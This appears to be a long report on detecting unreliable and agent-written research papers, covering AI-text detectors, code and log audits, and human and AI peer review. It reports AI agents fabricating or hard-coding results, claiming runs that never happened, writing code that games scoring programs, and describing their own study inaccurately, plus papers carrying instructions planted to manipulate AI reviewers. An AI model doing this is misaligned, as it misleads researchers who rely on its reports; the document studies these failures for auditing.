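| 5% | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| 5% | 99% | 5% | 51% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
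| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% |

Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% changes the result far more than catching nearly all the bad papers does, so the share of bad papers a detector catches isn't enough to judge it by. The AI checker that found 99% of the errors in a benchmark of policy papers might still be a poor screening tool if it also objected to many sound papers.

The same detector would be much more useful on a batch in which a fifth of the papers were bad. That is a reason to look harder at groups with a poor record, as ICLR does in its 2027 submission rules, which limit papers from author teams with nobody on the programme committee, the group that runs the reviewing. In the previous year, the conference rejected a quarter of such papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers from teams with a committee member. But ICLR also says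 that many papers from teams without a member were excellent. A group's record is a reasonable basis for deciding where to look first, but not for rejecting a paper.

Running another check on the flagged papers can help. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would flag 1,620 of the 1,800 bad papers and only 95 of the 1,900 good ones. About 94% of the papers flagged twice would be bad. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes. If both tend to flag simple English, for example, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms. Requesting raw data is a better second step because the result doesn't depend on the manuscript's style.

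This is also why arXiv imposes its one-year ban only when the evidence leaves no room for doubt. If it banned everyone whose paper a detector flagged in the first example, about half of the bans would be for sound papers.

### Detecting text that an AI wrote

Early detectors of AI-written text had much worse error rates than those in the example. OpenAI released one in January 2023. By the company's own figures, it recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If 5% of the texts screened were AI-written, only about 13% of the flagged texts would be AI-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool six months later because of its low accuracy.

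An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, though they were far more accurate on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors tended to flag predictable wording as AI-written, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary. A server relying on such a tool would have sent many honest papers from some countries for extra checks.

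Newer tools can be much more accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* and found that the best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. Those results may not hold for models released since, and somebody who wants to avoid detection can keep rewriting a text until it passes.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could flag mostly good papers. Suppose again that 2,000 of 40,000 submissions are bad, and that an AI wrote the text of all 2,000. If an AI also wrote the text of half of the good papers, the detector would correctly flag 2,000 bad papers and 19,000 good ones, so fewer than 10% of the flagged papers would be bad. Half may be too high, since a perfect detector might ignore papers in which an AI only polished the grammar. But arXiv allows authors to use AI if they report it, and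 openRxiv points out that AI is particularly useful to non-native English speakers.

A detector can also let through a paper that should be caught. Dolores-Cuenca calls detectors useless against mills because a customer can buy a finished paper and rewrite it by hand. A person could likewise rewrite every sentence of an agent's paper without checking any of its numbers, and a detector would then be correct to label the text human-written.

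It makes more sense to use detectors only to check what authors say about their use of AI. If the authors state that they wrote the paper without AI and a reliable detector flags the text as AI-written, the moderator has a reason to ask what else the agent did. The detector's result would still only show who wrote the text.

### What carries over to agents

Many signs of a paper mill come from poor tools, and agents have better ones. A language model is unlikely to write "unrefined information" for "raw data". It can draw a new graph for every paper, which leaves no reused images to find, and it can look up each reference before citing it. These checks are still worth running, because they take little effort and some people will use bad software, but passing them is now weak evidence of care.

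Agents also make it harder to reason from motive. Paper mills have paying customers, which gives an investigator people to look for. *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, describes fake papers submitted under fake names, which nobody could use on a CV. The writer suspects that somebody was testing whether an AI could fool editors, but admits to having no proof. The project behind Rachel So did something similar openly. The developers of FARS published its files and reported reviews that made it look bad. An investigator looking for a guilty author would have found none, even though the papers contained false claims. Screeners of agent-written studies therefore have to look for unreliable work, whether or not anybody meant to deceive.

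Comparing many papers at once should still work well. An agent that makes a mistake in its test software may repeat it in every study that uses the software. Papers under different people's names could then have the same unusual number of test questions, the same faulty baseline or the same strange code. A moderator reading one paper would be unlikely to notice this, but a server could search for it across its whole collection. The search could also link an agent's papers when they have human bylines and don't name the agent.

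Studies of language models could easily follow the same pattern as papers based on NHANES. Anybody with access to a model can ask it the same questions in a slightly different way and publish the result. If a server receives 50 papers that each test how one phrase in a prompt affects the same model's honesty, somebody should ask how many other phrases people tried. arXiv can already ask an author to combine several similar papers, but it would be harder to ask that of 50 authors who have never met.

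Programs could also look for the kind of mistakes Byrne and Labbé found. A paper about a language model contains many checkable facts, such as the model's release date and the number of questions in a benchmark. Some reported results are impossible, such as a 33% success rate in 20 trials, which no whole number of successes can produce. These checks would catch careless errors and clumsy fabrication, but not a genuine result from the wrong experiment.

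Asking for raw data is also useful when screening agent-written papers, though for a slightly different reason. A mill that made up a laboratory experiment may have nothing to send, or may need weeks to invent something. An agent's operator can usually attach the files within minutes, but an agent could invent those too, so receiving them proves little until somebody checks them against the paper and the logs. At the screening stage, collecting the files is useful mainly because they will still be available if a doubt comes up later. The request also shows which authors have no files.

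### Correct papers that nobody needs

Screening may become harder still if the papers that mills sell are correct. Dolores-Cuenca describes a mill that could operate within a few years, which would train one AI system to recognise mathematical questions that people consider important and have others try to solve thousands of them. Even if they solved only a small percentage, the mill would have publishable papers to sell, and it could discard incorrect proofs using a proof-checking program. Some of the experts Dolores-Cuenca consulted thought this plausible and could not think of a way for journals to detect it. The papers would contain real knowledge, but their buyers would be falsely named as authors, which would affect who gets jobs and grants.

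In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make a broader complaint about the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, which contain full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. They argue that a proof becomes part of mathematics only when people have read it, criticised it and used its ideas, and that a flood of unread proofs uses up the attention this requires. They go too far in calling the release "industrial pollution", since a solution to a problem that mathematicians wanted to solve is valuable even if it takes them years to understand. But their point about attention applies more strongly to results nobody asked for.

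In research on AI models, correct but trivial papers are easy to produce. An agent can choose an arbitrary task, accurately measure how well a model does it and report the score. The papers by Codex came close to this, as they were mostly accurate but often too narrow to be of much use. A server that screened only for errors would accept nearly all such papers. If it rejected narrow papers instead, it would lose some of the negative results and small improvements that Avasthi wants people to share. Moderators will have to judge some papers themselves, and they will sometimes be wrong.

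### When the paper is about the author's own model

A server can require authors to name the model that did the work and the model that the work is about, and mark the paper if a model tested itself. The usual declarations of interest don't cover this. The form would take a minute to fill in, although the server would have to trust the answers. The server could also look for papers that present a model's statements about itself as measurements of its behaviour. For example, a program might flag an abstract that calls a model honest when the methods section describes only a questionnaire.

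Screening cannot establish whether the finding is true. In the example of the 200 conversations, the agent might have run a fair test, run one that was far too easy, or never held the conversations at all. All three could produce the same manuscript, with real references, a sensible method and a result of zero out of 200. The submitter could also be a real person with an endorsement and no earlier papers that month, so a server would have no reason to reject the paper. But it could ask for the 200 conversations before posting the paper, while the author is still waiting for it to be posted and is likely to reply.

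## Checking a paper against its code and logs

Once a server or journal has an agent's files, somebody still has to compare them with the paper. Luo and colleagues measured how much the files help a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detect faults in research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. For each of the four faults they had studied, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked the model whether each project had it. When the model saw only the paper, the task and some rules on what to look for, it was right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. When it also saw the logs and code, it was right 74.0% of the time.

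The files helped most with test data that had leaked into training, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. A paper can describe training and test data as separate even when the code mixed them. Neither system had made this mistake in the earlier experiments, so the researchers planted it by editing the code and logs, and faults that occur naturally may be harder to find.

Even with the files, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault. If 100 of 1,000 papers had the fault, an auditor this accurate would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the other 900.

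### Four checks on 75 papers

An auditor can also break the job into narrower questions, some of which a program can answer. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google Cloud AI Research (2026) describe four such checks, which they applied to papers by five automated research systems.

The audit verifies a score by rerunning the submitted code on the task's official scoring program and comparing the result with the number in the paper. Some of these programs give slightly different scores each time, so the team ran each one five times and allowed a difference of 1% or 3σ/|s̄|, whichever was larger, where s̄ is the average score and σ is its standard deviation. A language model reads the code, the scoring program and the task description several times to look for broken task rules, and a majority vote decides whether the code games the scoring. A program looks up every reference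 in databases such as Semantic Scholar and CrossRef, and a language model examines close but inexact matches. Finally, a language model compares the method section with the code, again by majority vote. It accepts simplifications and fails a paper only if the code does something fundamentally different.

Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as scheduling database transactions, for a total of 75 papers. The score column leaves out one problem because its score depends on the speed of the machine, so the column covers only 12 papers per system.

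| System | Scores verified | Papers that broke task rules | Hallucinated references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

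The AI Scientist v2 and AutoResearchClaw each had only 42% of their scores verified. In four of The AI Scientist v2's seven failures, the paper gave the score of a different experiment. For example, one paper reported 25.39, the score of a variant the system had tried, but the submitted code scored 22.79. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found this kind of mix-up in most of the unsupported numbers they identified. AutoResearchClaw's failures were often technical. Some of its programs crashed because they needed helper files missing from the submission, and its copy of one scoring program differed from the official copy. In those cases, the paper may have accurately reported the scores the agent got.

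The results of the reference check also need some interpretation. DeepScientist wrote references from the model's memory, and 21% of them did not exist. AutoResearchClaw's three hallucinated references were all the same entry, which gave a real paper from 2013 the wrong title. The entry came from a reading list supplied with the software, so anybody who used the system on a related topic could have got the same false reference. The check also only establishes that a work exists, so an agent can pass it while citing a real paper for something the paper does not contain.

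A paper can report a nearly correct score but describe a method that its code doesn't use. One AutoResearchClaw paper on scheduling reported a score of 3,311, about 3% above the average of 3,214 that Meng and colleagues got when they reran the code. The paper credited the score to a system called "STAR", which supposedly saved time by estimating the cost of a schedule instead of simulating it. The code ran the full simulation every time and had none of STAR's other main features.

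ScientistOne, the auditors' own system, had the best results. It had an advantage because it was built to meet these requirements and checks its claims against the evidence before it finishes a paper. The other four systems had to be adapted to tasks they were not designed for, and the team blames that adaptation for most of The AI Scientist v2's rule violations. People confirmed every failure that the first three checks flagged, but nobody measured how many failures the checks missed.

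At least one of the missed failures was ScientistOne's. On a task about arranging tables, three systems found that they could move values into the wrong columns without the scoring program detecting it. The vote flagged AI-Researcher's version, but DeepScientist's got only two votes out of five and ScientistOne's got one, so the table counts those two as clean.

### Reading the code and running it

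The STAR paper would have passed a slightly looser score check, and only reading the code revealed the problem. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReAgent, an auditing tool that does both kinds of check. Its static check, which doesn't run the code, lists a paper's claims with the dataset, settings and reported number for each, then looks for the code behind them. It can find hard-coded results, missing methods, and components that exist but never run.

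The dynamic check runs the experiments and records the commands and outputs. ReAgent may repair a file path or install missing software, but it must not change the method. It then marks the result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

The team started with 188 code repositories from an automated research system called AutoSOTA. They set aside 92 as unverifiable because 79 lacked a dataset or trained model, ten had no source code and three had no report. Three team members then checked the other 96, using Claude models to suggest possible problems. They found a mismatch between text and code in 28. The most common kind was an algorithm that differed substantially from its description, followed by leaked test data or labels.

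In 33 of the 96 repositories, the code reproduced the reported numbers. Of those 33, 8 (24%) still had a mismatch between text and code, compared with 20 (32%) of the 63 that did not reproduce. Reproducing a paper's numbers is therefore weak evidence that the paper correctly describes where they came from.

One of the repositories used IHDP, a standard dataset for testing methods that estimate how much a treatment helps each person. The usual measure of error is √(Σ(τ̂ᵢ − τᵢ)² / n), where τᵢ is the true effect on person i, τ̂ᵢ is the estimated effect and n is the number of people. According to the report, adding "propensity features" and combining several models cut this error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, about 16%. A propensity is a person's estimated chance of getting the treatment, given their characteristics.

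ReAgent traced the claim to the evaluation code, which should have used propensities as extra inputs. It used an S-learner instead, a single model that predicts each person's outcome with and without the treatment and takes the difference as the effect. Rerunning the code would not have exposed this, because it runs and produces a score. But a researcher who read the report and added propensities to another model would be relying on evidence for a different method.

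A rerun may score lower than the paper reported because the repository is missing a file. Another repository reported an image quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent got only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, probably saved by mistake, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the process. It marked the result as blocked, whereas an auditor that compared only the two scores would have accused the paper of exaggerating.

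ReAgent's error rate is still high. Shen and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that it caught 23 of the 28 repositories with a mismatch but also flagged 16 of the 68 without one. An adapted version of Luo and colleagues' auditor caught all 28, but it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories.

### When a failed check is not a false claim

Auditors who treat every failed check as a false claim will accuse many honest authors. The STAI-X 2026 conference used an agent to check accepted papers before publication. Authors first filled in a checklist with the command that produced each table and figure, the expected result and anything that might prevent a rerun. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that 85 of the 133 checks were unsuccessful. In 68 of those, the agent saw no reason to ask the authors for anything.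 A check may fail, for example, because the experiment takes too long to rerun or uses private data.

Human reviewers approved 20 queries about ten of the 36 papers, and the authors settled all 20 by explaining the result or correcting their files. Dong and colleagues also mention an audit at another conference, where the organisers withdrew an accusation because the rerun had compared times in different units. Authors can clear up such mistakes if they know how the experiment worked, but a person who only gave an agent a topic may not know that.

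In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how mismatches arise as a project changes. They use the term "claim drift" for cases where researchers still present a claim as supported although it no longer agrees with its sources, code or experiments. The goal of one of their projects was to improve a traffic-forecasting model called Graph WaveNet by adding corrections to its predictions. The first version replaced Graph WaveNet altogether and did worse. Presenting this as a test of the corrections would have been claim drift. Researchers can change the plan as long as they update the report to match.

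The team audited claims made by their own system, Xcientist, and by three other systems. They calculated a "claim drift rate", which is the share of claims that either had a confirmed mismatch or could not be verified by the auditor. Xcientist's rates were between 3.6% and 16.7%, depending on the task and the kind of claim, while the other systems' rates were between 10% and 100%.

The name is misleading because most of the total was U, the claims left unresolved. One of the 100% rates came from 16 claims that the auditor could not verify, none of them a confirmed mismatch. Across all four systems, the audit confirmed 17 mismatches and left 198 records unresolved. GPT-6 Astra then searched for more evidence on those 198 and found support for 135 and mismatches in 35, but could not settle the other 28. Only one of the 35 new mismatches was Xcientist's, so better record-keeping may not be its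 only advantage. But here too the developers audited their own system and it came out best, and an outside team might have ranked the systems differently.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program, which certifies a number only if the surrounding text also points to the right run and metric. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certificates. But they could also trace most of the numbers it declined to certify (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so a number without a certificate may still be supported. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the genuine numbers than the program did, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

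### Errors that agree with each other

All these checks look for disagreement, so they can miss an error repeated in every file. The independent researcher Zhaohe Dong (2026) tested this in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* with 74 correct programs from a scientific coding benchmark. Each program came with a clean and a faulty version of its log, results file and short report. In 49 of the faulty versions, the documents disagreed with one another. In the other 25, all three gave the same wrong value, either a thousand times too large or 5% off.

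A program that traced every number to its source caught all 49 reports with numbers that didn't match their sources, but it missed all 25 faulty reports with numbers that matched. A language model from a different company than the model that wrote the code caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated that a result should be 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 catches relied on wrong calculations.

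The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean versions. Eight of those contained real mistakes that Dong had made in preparing them, so anyone measuring an auditor's false alarms should read the flagged versions before counting them. The programs were small enough for a model to work through by hand, which it could not do for a week of training on a large dataset. In a separate test with tables of 120 rows, the same auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with a shuffled target column.

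The auditor's accuracy also depends on how its task is worded. When the instructions described a whole scientific problem but the program solved only one step of it, the auditor flagged 68.7% of correct programs. When the instructions described that step instead, it flagged 36.0% of correct programs, but it also caught fewer of the faulty ones (72.8%, down from 87.7%).

An AI agent designed these studies and was one of the raters, and no human rated anything. This would be a serious weakness if the results depended on the ratings, but the main comparison uses faults that Dong's team of models planted, and the plan for that comparison was fixed before the first model call.

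### Who kept the log

Errors that are consistent between a paper and its data are a practical worry because agents often write the files that auditors compare. *PRBench* (2026) had agents reproduce results from physics papers. When a simulation crashed or ran too slowly, some agents filled the output file using a simplified formula, a fitted curve or hard-coded values, although the instructions forbade this. The resulting "raw" data had the right format and could match the paper exactly, so an auditor would need to read the code to discover the problem.

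Agents may also write that they ran something when they did not. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched model answers for statements that a program had run and returned a result. Two experts confirmed that ten of these statements were made up. The search looked only for certain wording, so it may have missed others.

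Even so, agents rarely seem to hide the evidence when they fabricate results. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites a study called FabScore in which 85.9% of fabricated results contradicted logs that already existed. *VeriLoop* also describes a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, such as a score typed directly into a print command, or random numbers that replace the data if the real file fails to load. The scan is free to run, but it may become less useful if developers train agents to pass such checks, since an agent could learn to make the files agree without doing the work.

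An agent may describe its files inaccurately, so a reviewer needs to open them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Fable 5 was helping to write a paper about a group of models that included itself. It presented accurate tables from the results files, along with three unsupported claims about how the study worked. After the author checked the documents, the model replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single incident, but accurate tables could easily lead a busy author to trust the description beside them.

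A log is much stronger evidence if a separate program records every command, output and model call, and the agent cannot edit the record. The system Dong tested keeps such a record, including the cost of each call and a hash of each prompt. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can show that a log hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, but not that the log was accurate to begin with or that the operator hasn't withheld others. For a study of a commercial model, the company's billing records would help show whether the 200 reported conversations took place and whether the operator actually ran 2,000.

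Few auditors can check a paper against its code and logs, because the logs are usually missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% release code and 71% release prompts, but only 38% release random seeds or execution traces. About two thirds disclose how they select results, but that figure is less certain because two raters agreed on only 60% of a small sample. The survey did not test whether the code runs. In the AutoSOTA collection, most of the unverifiable repositories had code but lacked the data or trained model needed to use it.

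### What a consistent paper can still get wrong

A paper can match its code and logs and still support a false conclusion. DeepScientist's table-arranging program scored 0.697, and the score check confirmed that number, but the program had put values in the wrong columns. The audit had reproduced a score that measured the wrong thing. An accurate report of the 200 conversations would have the same problem if the conversations were too easy.

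Someone has to read the prompts to settle this, because comparing files can't show whether the prompts would tempt a dishonest model or whether "hiding a mistake" covers the cases that matter. Readers can at least judge both points themselves if the authors release the prompts.

### What to ask for in a study of model behaviour

Checking a study of how a model behaves takes more than the code and data that would be enough for an ordinary computing paper, because the model is part of the experiment. The model's name is not enough either, because companies update and withdraw models, and settings such as the amount of reasoning can change the answers. Luo and colleagues had to substitute an OpenAI model when Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which The AI Scientist v2 used to write code. If the model in a safety study is no longer available, the saved outputs may be the only evidence left.

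Even with the same version, a rerun will rarely give identical answers. Suppose a model hides its mistakes in 10 of 200 conversations in the original study and 18 of 200 in a rerun, a difference of 4 percentage points. If the true rate were the same both times, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 2.6 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time, so the rerun doesn't contradict the original. The authors should therefore say in advance how close a rerun has to be to count as a match.

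The authors also have to release every run, including pilots and failures. If a model hides its mistakes in 2% of conversations, the chance that a batch of 50 conversations contains no hidden mistakes is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With five batches, the chance that at least one contains none is 1 − (1 − 0.36)⁵, or about 90%. An agent that ran five batches and published only the best could therefore report no hidden mistakes about 90% of the time, and its paper would match the log of that batch.

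Another model often grades the conversations, and its mistakes directly affect the result. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report in which DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed it had checked its analysis against a catalogue of 30 passages from one historical text and 14 from another. The code contained no such catalogue, yet the automated grader gave the report full marks. Readers need the grader's exact version and instructions, its verdict on every conversation, and a sample of conversations that people have graded independently. The sample should include conversations the grader passed, because wrongly passing them could lead to a false finding of safety.

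A plan registered in advance limits how far the authors can adjust the question to fit the results. It should fix the prompts, the number of conversations, the definition of a hidden mistake and the rule for stopping. After seeing the results, an agent can write a convincing plan in seconds, so a file in its own folder doesn't prove that the plan came first. The plan has to be in a public registry with a date that the operator can't change, and an auditor should compare that date with the date of the first recorded call to the model.

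| What to ask for | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Code, data and a list of required software | Whether the method matches the paper and the analysis runs |
| Exact model version, settings and dates | Which model the result applies to |
| Every prompt, including hidden instructions and tool descriptions | Whether the test was too easy or too easy to recognise |
| Raw outputs from all runs, including pilots and failures | Whether the authors chose the best results |
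| The grader's version, instructions and verdicts, with a sample marked by people | Whether the counts are right |
| A log that the agent could not edit, with times and numbers of calls | Whether the runs took place and how many there were |
| A plan in a public registry | Whether the question or measure changed afterwards |
| A link from each main number to its file and run | Whether the number belongs to the right experiment |

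An auditor with only an hour can still learn a lot by reading 20 of the 200 conversations, chosen at random. If the grader had missed 30 hidden mistakes, the sample would have about a 97% chance of including at least one. If it had missed only four, the chance would be about 35%, so the auditor would need to read many more conversations to have a good chance of finding one.

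## What human and AI reviewers can establish

Few papers get an audit like that. Most get only peer review, typically by three or four people. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't require them to verify every line. Acceptance therefore mostly shows that the reviewers found the paper convincing, and language models are good at writing convincingly.

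### Agent-written papers that passed

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers submitted three papers written by that system to a workshop at ICLR. The organisers had agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some submissions were by an AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The researchers had decided in advance to withdraw all three, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted that one.

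The workshop accepted 70% of its papers, compared with 32% at the main conference. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider says that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into such a workshop. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, and at most one 22% of the time. One success in three is therefore about what to expect from average or slightly weaker submissions. The team's own researchers thought one paper was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

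People had also selected the most promising outputs at every stage and checked that the code ran and matched the idea. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* argues that without this selection the system would still have written the same three papers, along with others and at a greater total cost. But any estimate of how often the system writes a good paper has to count those others too.

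Zochi, an agent from the company Intology, got a paper into a more selective venue. Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* reports that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted the paper for its main programme in 2025. ACL had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before, and the paper's score put it in the top 8.2%. An ICLR workshop had also accepted an earlier version. People chose the general topic, made the figures, verified the results and code, and wrote the replies to the reviewers. The acceptance is good evidence that Zochi can do most of the work on a publishable paper, but weaker evidence of what it would have submitted without help.

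Intology says this was the only paper it submitted. That matters because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, as Kirgis and colleagues warn. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of n papers gets in is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 90% for 45 papers. Those 45 papers would cost $6,300 at Scientific American's estimate of $140 per AI Scientist paper. The announcement would look the same as one from a developer whose only submission got in.

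### When two committees judge the same paper

A paper's outcome also depends on who reviews it. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 25, then about half of those disagreements must be papers that only the first committee accepts, so the second committee rejects about half of the first one's choices. Two committees that accepted 25 papers at random would disagree about 37 or 38. The real committees disagreed less than that, but many papers near the threshold got in partly by luck.

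One acceptance is even weaker evidence that the results are true. Both committees read the same manuscript, so neither would have had much chance of noticing if an agent had taken the paper's main number from the wrong run.

### Letting the original authors grade the agent

Kirgis and colleagues developed an alternative they call a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote it grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

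The team took research questions from two NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and web access. On a six-point scale, the graders gave the agent-written paper on personas a 2 and the one on tabular data a 1, both clear rejections. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

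The logs showed five recurring failures. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, and abandoned reasonable ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of finding a better experiment. Neither agent started over, although the one working on tables had given up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours. They managed their resources badly and left more than half of the money for model use unspent. They also strayed from their instructions. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

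Neither agent appeared to have hidden or misrepresented its experiments. Subordinate agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case, so both papers might have passed a check against their files. The objections were to the papers' reasoning. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to go from a few unsuccessful signals to the claim that no useful signal exists inside the model. An agent would make the same leap if it found no hidden mistakes in 200 conversations and concluded that the model was honest.

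The team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software, in case the first set-up had held Claude back. Sol found a more realistic dataset, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and reproduced nearly all the same failures.

Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Even an agent that succeeded 78% of the time would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The graders were co-authors of the evaluation, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The scores were so low that a modest bias would not have changed the verdicts. However, the results cover only two demanding questions and may not apply to more routine research.

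### Agents4Science

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* describes a conference where AI systems did most of the writing and reviewing. The organisers had three models score the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6, using the NeurIPS guidelines. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 then went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48.

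| AI reviewer | Average score for all papers | Average gap from the human score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three AI reviewers had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned on human reviews from ICLR. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.48, so the models agreed to some extent on which papers were better. But they used the scale very differently, and a paper's average could depend heavily on how high Gemini's score was. The gaps between the AI and human scores cover only the 79 papers that the AI reviewers rated favourably, and nobody checked whether the AI reviewers had rejected good papers.

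The AI reviewers were useful for finding contradictions. All three noticed that one paper named different biomarkers as its main result in different places, and one caught a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. They were less reliable at judging the quality of the work. Gemini described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were incomplete or that the paper included only the good results.

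A separate program searched the web for every reference. It found no suspicious references in 111 papers (44%) and flagged at least one in each of the others. Some of the flagged works may exist, since a search can miss them. Another program found two papers with instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

Critics objected to the idea of a conference of papers written and reviewed by AI. Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I* quotes Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney, who argues that science depends on human interpretation and critique and that nobody should mistake such a conference for scholarship. James Evans of the University of Chicago thinks language models are too agreeable to produce the conflict that groundbreaking work needs. Matthew Gombolay of Georgia Tech cites earlier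 research in which AI reviewers were worse than people at judging novelty and significance.

Ciriello's objection would apply even if the AI reviewers were accurate, so measuring their accuracy can't resolve it. The other two objections can be tested. Gombolay suggests that an existing conference could assign papers at random to human or AI review and see which process leads to more breakthroughs. That would take years, but a conference could learn sooner which process catches more errors. NeurIPS (2026) has an experiment with AI-assisted reviewing at its main conference and a workshop with a track for AI-led papers.

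### How AI reviewers go wrong

AI reviewers do better than chance at telling stronger conference papers from weaker ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that they could do this with 66–83% accuracy, and that stronger models did better. But their mistakes often differ from people's. The AI Scientist's makers built an Automated Reviewer that combines five AI reviews into one verdict, and compared it with NeurIPS committees. Both scored 66% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. However, one NeurIPS committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the other had rejected, while the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected in 2025.

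Suppose that 25 of 100 papers deserve acceptance. At those rates, the human committee would accept 12 of those 25 and 13 of the other 75. The Automated Reviewer would accept 21 of the 25 and 39 of the 75. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers came from different conferences, but it suggests that a reviewer can match people's overall accuracy and still accept three times as many weak papers.

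AI reviewers can also overrate a well-written paper that has little new in it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a paper that an AI system scored 77, in its upper band, although human reviewers had rejected it and one had called the method an arguably trivial combination of existing techniques. Ratings also depend on which model reviews the paper. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that Gemini was more generous than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including to some rejected papers, much as it had been at Agents4Science.

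These weaknesses make claims about AI scores hard to interpret. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system whose papers got higher average ratings from AI reviewers than human papers did. The project page lists averages of 7.5 out of 10 from one AI reviewer and 5.7 from another, both above the averages for accepted papers at two top conferences. But the system puts its work through simulated peer review before it finishes, so it may have learned what AI reviewers reward. The team also reports that the papers passed checks of their scores, references and code, which is more useful evidence than the ratings.

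Unsound papers can also persuade AI reviewers. *BadScientist* (2025) tested this with papers that an agent had designed to be convincing without doing sound research. The AI reviewers often gave them scores high enough for acceptance, sometimes in the same review that raised a concern about the paper's integrity. When the reviewers also had to look for integrity problems, they raised more concerns but accepted more papers. An editor who uses AI reviews should therefore read the written concerns before the score.

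### Do AI reviewers favour AI papers?

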